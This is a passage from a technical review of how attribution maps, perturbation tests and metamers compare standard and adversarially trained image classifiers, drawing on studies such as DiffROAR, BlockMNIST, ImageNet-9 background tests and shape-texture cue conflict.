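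All of these tests measure how well the attribution method works. A comparison between a standard and a robust network depends more on whether the method works equally well on both.

### Training new networks on the selected pixels

Shah and colleagues asked whether the pixels with the largest gradients really say more about the label than those with the smallest. Their test, DiffROAR, works like this:

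1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top *k*% of each image's pixels, and another that keeps only the bottom *k*%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

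A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the pixels with small gradients were more useful. A network that has only seen whole pictures may fail on mostly blank ones simply because they look strange, so the test includes new training. When Shah and colleagues skipped this training, the results were inconsistent across types of network.

They ran the test on four datasets, averaging over five runs each. SVHN consists of photos of house numbers, and ImageNet-10 of 80,000 photos in ten broad classes:

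| Dataset | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Positive | Positive, 10 to 30 points higher at *k* = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mostly no better than random | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | Negative below *k* = 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | Negative below *k* = 40% | Positive |

Larger perturbation budgets gave higher scores on every dataset. The pattern also held for three other network designs. At *k* = 20%, their standard versions scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, and their robust versions scored about 15.

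These results are strong evidence that plain gradients are accurate for robust networks and inaccurate for standard ones only if the new network learns the same features as the original. DiffROAR measures how useful the pixels are to the new network, and the original may have used something else. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, which is doubtful for standard networks. Suppose a standard network relies on a faint checkerboard, and its map correctly marks the pixels where the checkerboard is strongest. If the test keeps 10% of the pixels, scattered over a black background, it breaks up the checkerboard, and the new network has to use something else. An accurate map could then score badly because the pattern it marks doesn't survive the test.

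The shape formed by the kept pixels could also favour robust networks. Their gradients follow outlines, so keeping only the top pixels in a picture of a bird may leave the bird's outline against the blanked background. The new network could recognise that outline even if the colours of the kept pixels weren't useful. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the removed pixels with random noise, but noise doesn't fully hide which pixels they kept.

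### Digits in a known place

To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the information was. Each picture stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other always contains the same square pattern of lines. The digit is at the top in half of the pictures and at the bottom in the rest.

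Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the square changed almost none of their predictions, so neither kind was using it. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted the square as well as the digit, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. The result was the same with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard networks' gradients marked the square because other pictures have a digit there. They call this feature leakage. To test it, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of standard networks trained on this version highlighted only the digit.

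The standard network's output would change if someone began to draw a digit over the square, and the leaky gradient correctly measures that kind of response. It misleads readers who take it to show which part of the existing picture led to the label.

Shah and colleagues prove a theorem about inputs with ten numbers, where one of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and gives the label, and the other nine are zero. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they show that there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large on the first five positions and zero on the rest. Standard training approaches such a classifier if it converges. The classifier in effect adds up the first five numbers, so the position that holds the signal gets only a fifth of the total gradient, although the other four are zero.

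For adversarial training, they offer a conjecture backed by experiments. The robust network looks at each of the five positions separately and ignores any value between −1/3 and +1/3. Up to a constant, its output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left[\max(0,\ 3x_i - 1) - \max(0,\ -3x_i - 1)\right]$$

With a single +1, only that position is outside the ignored range, so only it has a gradient. If an attacker can change each number by 0.35, the +1 can fall to 0.65 and the four zeros to −0.35. The standard network's sum is then 0.65 − 4 × 0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong label. The robust network gets 0.95 from the signal and −0.05 from each of the other four positions, for a total of 0.75, which still gives the correct label.

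On unaltered inputs, both networks give the same answers, based on the only number in the input that isn't zero, yet their gradients look completely different. The networks do differ in how they would respond to inputs that never occur in the data, but it would be wrong to conclude from the gradients that the standard network bases its decisions on five positions at once.

However, BlockMNIST establishes only which part of the image a network uses. Even if a robust network's map shows the whole digit, the network might be using the hole in the middle of the 0 or just the amount of white ink.

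### Do integrated gradients have the same weakness?

In the example with ten numbers, integrated gradients don't leak if the baseline is all zeros. The empty positions match the baseline, so they score zero in both networks, and the signal gets all the credit. If the baseline is −0.5 everywhere, the signal gets 43% of the credit in the standard network and 56% in the robust one.

In BlockMNIST, the unused block contains a square, and attribution does leak into it. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues show maps made with integrated gradients and four other methods. Integrated gradients highlighted both the digit and the square for standard networks, but only the digit for robust networks. When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' maps also highlighted only the digit. The researchers judged these maps by eye, so the amount of leakage is unknown.

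The original DiffROAR experiments used only plain gradients. Cai and colleagues have since tested integrated gradients in a similar way, though only on standard networks. They were trying to explain why popular methods had done no better than random on an older test, ROAR. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores, trains a new network and treats a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the map is good. But if it ranks pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, pixels with negative scores stay in the image. Those pixels often lie on the object too, so the new network can still recognise it. DiffROAR avoids this problem because it ranks pixels by the size of the gradient, regardless of sign.

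Cai and colleagues' alternative compares keeping the highest-scoring pixels with removing the pixels whose scores are largest in absolute value. Instead of training a new network, they retrain only the last layer of the original one, so the rest of it keeps detecting the same features. They then measure the area between the two accuracy curves as the proportion of altered pixels grows. Higher is better:

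| Dataset | Network | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 26.01 | 72.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | −1.44 | 20.03 |
| STL-10 | EfficientNet | −0.41 | 21.67 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 2.84 | 21.50 |
| ImageNet | Swin-T (a transformer) | −5.02 | 3.31 |

The plain gradient did as badly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as Shah and colleagues' results suggest, but integrated gradients did far better on four of the five networks. So the plain gradient's failure on standard networks may not fully carry over to integrated gradients.

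The test may overstate how well integrated gradients works, though, because Cai and colleagues replace removed pixels with the same baseline values that the method starts from. A pixel that already matches the baseline scores zero, and removing it changes nothing, so integrated gradients cannot be wrong about those pixels.

Cai and colleagues propose two explanations for the collapse on Swin-T. The output may be saturated along most of the path, so that the average consists mostly of uninformative gradients, or pixels may cancel each other out. For the function (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² with an image of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the two values are equal all along the path, so both gradients are zero and neither pixel gets any credit, even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points on the path makes the values unequal, and it raised the Swin-T score from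 3.31 to 30.05.

Neither study measured the accuracy of integrated gradients on both standard and robust networks. The BlockMNIST maps and Günther and colleagues' theory suggest that gradient-based maps are more accurate on robust networks than on standard ones. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that this gap may be smaller for integrated gradients than for plain gradients.

If the method is more accurate on the robust network than on the standard one, a diffuse map is weak evidence of which features the standard network uses. Suppose that 90% of standard networks that use faint patterns all over the face have diffuse maps, but so do 80% of those that mainly use the eyes and hair. If the two kinds of network were equally likely beforehand, seeing a diffuse map would raise the probability that the network uses faint patterns from 50% to only 53%. A concentrated map of a robust network is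 better evidence about that network, at least about which parts of the image it uses.

Feature leakage could have affected the face-recognition study. Faces appear in different positions in uncropped photos, so a patch of skin in one portrait is where the eyes or hair are in another. A standard network's map could leak credit onto that patch even if the network recognises people by their eyes. In tightly cropped photos, the eyes are nearly always in the same place, as the digits were in the version of BlockMNIST with clean maps. If leakage explains the extra credit on skin, the difference between standard and robust networks should be larger after training on uncropped photos. Struppek and colleagues trained both kinds of network on both cropped and uncropped photos, so they could check this with their existing networks.

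## What do tests that change the images or the training show?

Different networks can have the same attribution map, so you can't tell from a map alone which features a network uses. A more direct test is to change the images or the training and record what the network then does. These tests support the idea that robust networks respond to things people can see, but they also show that those things are often outside the labelled object.

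### Perturbations that change what people see

If a robust network depends on features people recognise, a change to an image that alters the network's answer should often alter a person's answer too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with photos of animals in nine categories, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. They computed perturbations with a standard ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. People recruited online then saw each altered photo for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine labels.

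The main results are for perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 30, which are much larger than those in adversarial training. Spread evenly over a photo, a perturbation of this length changes every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. Random noise of the same length doesn't stop people from recognising a picture, and two ImageNet photos typically differ by about 130.

When the perturbation came from the standard network, people nearly always gave the original label. When it came from the robust network with a budget of 3, about 90% of their answers changed to another category. The researchers also computed perturbations towards a chosen category, and people then picked that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real photo of the chosen category, with the change limited to the same length, had almost no effect. When the images started as random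 coloured noise, people still picked the chosen category 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories were unconvincing.

This is strong evidence that robust networks respond to visible features, and it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a map. But the match with people is incomplete. People needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second network of the same kind did before their answers changed as often. Perturbations made with networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget were also much less effective at steering people's answers, and most of the networks whose maps researchers have compared were trained that way. The perturbations also show what would change the network's answer from "dog" to "frog", which may not be what made it answer "dog".

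### Training towards non-robust features

Researchers can also do the opposite, training a network to follow faint perturbations, and see whether its visible features disappear. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* did this with ten ResNet-152s trained on FaceScrub, the celebrity photos from the face-recognition study. Five of the networks, chosen at random, had standard training. The other five were also rewarded for following a faint perturbation that pointed to one person when the photo showed another. The researchers then tried to reconstruct the celebrities' faces from each network. A separate classifier recognised the right person in 84% of the reconstructions from the standard networks, but only 6.5% of those from the others.

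The classifier that judged the reconstructions had standard training, so it might itself respond to patterns people can't see. In the follow-up, Smith and colleagues had an adversarially trained classifier judge the same reconstructions as well. They also measured how far each reconstruction was from the person's real photos according to FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network:

| Network | Accuracy on test photos | Recognised by standard judge | Recognised by robust judge | FaceNet distance |
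|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Trained towards non-robust features | 94.1% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.225 |
| Adversarially trained, smaller budget | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarially trained, larger budget | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

The network trained towards non-robust features recognised faces almost as accurately as the standard one, but neither judge could recognise much in its reconstructions. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network's features are visible. Smith and colleagues also changed the reconstruction method, which raised the standard judge's figure for another privacy defence from 10.5% to 69.2%. The figure for this network stayed at 5.8%, so its faces were probably hidden from more than one method.

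Whether adversarial training makes the reconstructions more recognisable than standard training depends on the judge. The standard judge recognised more faces from the standard network, the robust judge recognised more from the robust networks, and the FaceNet distances were similar. Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest the robust judge may be closer to human opinion, but neither reconstruction study relied on people to judge the faces.

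Smith and colleagues also tested whether robustness predicts how much can leak. They fitted a formula to the standard network and three privacy defences, then applied it to other defences and training methods. With the improved reconstructions and the robust judge, the formula explained about 74% of the variation in leakage (pseudo-R² of 0.740, compared with 0.598 for the usual method and judge). This fits the claim that robust features carry more of a face's visible content, although a correlation across networks can have other causes.

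### Robust networks and backgrounds

A visible feature may still have nothing to do with the object. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained networks, all ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Ten had ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5, and ten had ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. On five benchmarks, they generally relied more on backgrounds than standard networks did:

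| Benchmark | What changes | Adversarially trained compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Objects get a background from their own class or from a random one | Random backgrounds did more harm to 9 of 10 ℓ2 networks and 5 of 10 ℓ∞ networks |
| Waterbirds | Land birds and water birds appear on the usual or the wrong background | Wrong backgrounds did more harm to all ten ℓ2 networks and 6 of 10 ℓ∞ networks |
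| RIVAL10 | Noise covers the object or the background | Relatively less sensitive to the object, with either norm |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise covers the relevant region or the rest | Relatively less sensitive to the relevant region with ℓ2, but not consistently with ℓ∞ |
| ObjectNet | Household objects appear in unusual places and positions | Accuracy fell by a larger proportion |

The ImageNet-9 background gap is a network's accuracy on pictures with backgrounds from the same class minus its accuracy on pictures with random backgrounds. Both sets of pictures are cut and pasted, so the gap doesn't just reflect the odd look of pasted objects. The gap was 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the one with an ℓ2 budget of 5. For Waterbirds, the researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new last layer, using a set of pictures in which 95% had the usual background.

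Lower accuracy might explain some of this. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 labels only 56.13% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly, against 75.80% for the standard one. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that the creators of ImageNet-9 found that more accurate networks relied less on backgrounds. A less accurate standard network, such as the suite's ResNet-18, would therefore be a useful comparison. Its accuracy is 69.79%, close to the 70.43% of the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 1.

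Moayeri and colleagues tried to account for differences in accuracy by dividing each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was lower for the robust networks. The equivalent ratio for ImageNet-C, where blur and noise damage both object and background, was about the same for all the networks. Lower accuracy is therefore a less likely explanation for the robust networks' lower ObjectNet ratio, though ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects as well as the background. The background results also held for ℓ2 training in six other network designs. With ℓ∞ training, some wider ResNet-50s had smaller gaps than the standard version.

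### Why adversarial training can favour a background

Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference between the norms with a linear model. It predicts a number *y* as a weighted sum ⟨*θ*, *x*⟩ of features, some of which are core features that determine *y* and the rest spurious ones that merely go with them. An attacker with an ℓ*p* budget of ε can shift the prediction by at most ε‖*θ*‖*_q*, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1. If the features and errors follow bell curves, the average worst-case squared error is

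$$L(\theta) = \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

Here σ_θ is the typical size of the error without an attack. Standard training only has to make σ_θ small, and σ_θ is smallest when the model ignores the spurious features. Adversarial training also has to keep ‖*θ*‖*_q* small to limit the effect of an attack, so it may lead to a slightly larger σ_θ.

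To see how the norm matters, take one core feature and one spurious feature that is almost a copy of it. These weights all give nearly the same predictions:

| Core weight | Spurious weight | Size of the spurious feature | Attacker's reach, ℓ2 | Attacker's reach, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Same as core | ε | ε |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Same as core | 0.71ε | ε |
| 0 | 0.33 | Three times core | 0.33ε | 0.33ε |

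An ℓ2 attacker has one budget for all features, so spreading the weight across features forces the attacker to spread the budget too. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε at once, so spreading the weight doesn't help. But if the spurious feature has a larger scale, a smaller weight on it has the same effect on the prediction, which helps against both attackers. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, ℓ2 training moved more weight to the spurious features as the budget grew. Under ℓ∞ training, this happened only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

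A lake or a lawn fills many pixels and differs strongly from other backgrounds, so a background plausibly acts like a large-scale feature. But the linear model keeps core and spurious features separate, while in a photo they can share the same pixels. The model also doesn't explain why ℓ∞ training sometimes made networks rely less on backgrounds than standard training did.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer an explanation for that based on linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. They varied how reliably the spurious feature matched the label and how easily each feature separated the classes. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on balanced test data when the spurious feature matched the label only moderately often, or when it matched very often but the core feature separated the classes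 more easily. When the spurious feature nearly always matched the label and was also easier to separate, training with either norm did harm. The experiments used only artificial data, because nobody has a good way to measure how easily an object and its background each separate the classes in real photos.

Another experiment by Moayeri and colleagues shows that a spurious feature can protect a network from attack. They tinted most CIFAR-10 pictures from the first five classes red and most from the other five green, then trained networks on them with standard training. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. The tint raised one colour by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 brightness steps, and a perturbation of 8/255 can undo only 8 of those steps.

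The tint, like a grassy background, is robust and visible but irrelevant to what the picture shows. The fine texture of a bird's feathers is relevant because it belongs to the bird, but it may be too faint to see and easy to disrupt. Adversarial training directly rewards only robustness, not visibility or relevance.

Relevance is also a matter of degree. Luo (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, removed the backgrounds from ImageNet photos. Accuracy fell sharply for some classes and hardly changed or even rose for others. Luo concludes that even robust networks rely on context, and that some of this context is useful evidence that training shouldn't remove.

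### Why the maps suggest the opposite

In the face-recognition study's maps, the standard network, rather than the robust one, appeared to use the background. The dataset could explain this disagreement with Moayeri and colleagues' results. Fish usually appear in water, but different actors may be photographed in similar places, so using the background would do little to help an adversarially trained network identify them. The norm could also matter, because the face study's small budget of 4/255 is consistent with ℓ∞ training, for which the background results were mixed.

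But neither can be the whole explanation, because the same disagreement appears within ImageNet for networks trained with an ℓ2 budget. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta's ResNet-50, trained with a budget of 3.0, had a larger share of its integrated gradients inside the object's bounding box than the standard ResNet-50. Moayeri and colleagues' suite includes a ResNet-50 with the same norm and budget, and nearly all of their ℓ2 networks depended more on backgrounds than standard networks did.

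That points to the method. Speckle and feature leakage can put credit on a background that a standard network hardly uses. With invented numbers, both findings can be true at once:

| | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Real credit on the object | 6 | 1.6 |
| Real credit on the background | 1 | 0.6 |
| Noise in the map, half of it on the background | 10 | 0 |
| Background's share of the map | 35% | 27% |
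| Background's share without the noise | 14% | 27% |

The map suggests that adversarial training reduced reliance on the background, although the background's real share almost doubled. The example also shows that "relying more on the background" can mean either that the background moves the score further or that it changes the answer more easily. The background moves the robust network's score by less than before (0.6 instead of 1), but the score is also smaller, so a misleading background overturns the answer more easily. The background gap measures reliance in the second sense, by how often answers change.

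For ImageNet networks, the background tests deserve more weight than the maps because they measure how the networks respond when the background changes. Whether the face networks rely on backgrounds is still an open question. Pasting each actor onto backgrounds from other actors' photos, as in ImageNet-9, would test this.

### Pictures that only a network recognises

Gaziv and colleagues looked for changes that alter a network's classification. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead looked for very different pictures that produce the same response in a network. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until the activations at one stage of the network matched those for a real photo. Every later stage then matched too, so the network classified both pictures the same way.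 They call the resulting picture a metamer, a term from colour vision research for stimuli that differ physically but look identical. Ilyas and colleagues had used similar matching to build their stripped training set, but started from an unrelated photo.

If a network relied only on features people recognise, the matched picture should contain them. For standard networks, it usually didn't. When people sorted pictures matched at the last stages into 16 categories, they did little better than guessing. Many of these pictures looked like plain noise. Networks trained on larger datasets or without labels had the same problem.

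Adversarial training made the pictures easier to recognise for all five of the image networks first tested, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Requiring the pictures to be smooth made those from a standard network easier to recognise, but still harder than those from an adversarially trained one, so adversarial training does more than remove speckle. People still failed to recognise many of the pictures from the late stages of robust networks, even though someone choosing from 16 categories can get some badly distorted pictures right.

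More robust networks didn't reliably produce more recognisable pictures. Across 26 networks of all kinds, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust versions of AlexNet, an early image network. One smoothed its internal activations before shrinking them, and the other had first layers modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised the matched pictures from the smoothing network far more often. The students in Bhusal and colleagues' study likewise preferred maps from a network with added blur, so smoothing may make features more recognisable in a way that robustness alone doesn't.

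These results are compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' findings, because a network can respond mainly to visible changes in a real photo and still accept strange pictures far from any photo. But the matched pictures show that a robust network's features differ from a person's, even where the two overlap.

The search method also affects how unrecognisable the pictures are. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches without gradients for equivalent pictures that are as different as possible from the original. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these pictures much more often than they recognised metamers, even though these pictures were further from the originals. A standard network therefore treats many recognisable variations of a photo, as well as noise, as equivalent to the photo. Searches that start from noise tend to find the unrecognisable equivalents.

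### Shape and texture

The usual test of whether a network relies on shape or texture, called cue conflict, combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. The shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. By this measure, adversarial training makes networks much more like people, who mostly go by shape.

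Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that this result is misleading. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. The bias can therefore rise when a network gets worse at textures, even if it gets no better at shapes. Many of the combined pictures are also hard to read, and people often disagreed about which texture they showed.

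Kim and colleagues built a new test from 6,000 photos in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as clocks, and ten a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. The test pictures keep only the shape or only the texture. The network chooses among all its usual classes and scores 1 if it ranks the right one first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on. For ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, the average scores were:

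| Training | Shape bias, cue conflict | Shape score, new test | Texture score, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.222 | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 1 | 0.531 | 0.536 | 0.541 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 5 | 0.738 | 0.429 | 0.503 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 0.736 | 0.527 | 0.504 |

The shape bias more than tripled on the old test, but on the new one none of the three robust networks in the table was better at shapes than the standard network, and the one with an ℓ2 budget of 5 was clearly worse. Across all twelve adversarially trained networks, there was no significant preference for shape or texture. The new results cast doubt on the claim that robust networks have cleaner maps because they rely more on shape.

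However, the new test isn't neutral about whether adversarial training favours shape or texture. Kim and colleagues assumed it should favour neither, and counted agreement with this assumption in the test's favour. They reasoned that perturbed pictures look almost the same as the originals. Networks trained with large perturbation budgets are also less accurate in general, which could lower both scores.

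Even a real preference for shape would not settle whether a network uses recognisable features. Honeycomb and zebra stripes are textures, but anyone can see them and would accept them as reasons for a label. The non-robust patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments are far fainter. Feather and colleagues also tested two networks trained on photos with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape. People were no better at recognising these networks' matched pictures than those from standard networks.

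Other changes to the training improved the response to shape much more than adversarial training did. One ResNet-50, trained on photos that had been blended, partly covered or recoloured, scored 0.853 for shape and 0.678 for texture on Kim and colleagues' test. Newer designs also did well. CMT-B, which combines convolutions with a transformer, scored 0.887 and 0.623, although its training also included blended photos. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025), which separates shape from texture in a different way, also found that convolutional networks favour texture while transformers are nearly balanced. Kim and colleagues' transformers did not have adversarial training, so their scores don't show how it would affect the response to shape in these designs.
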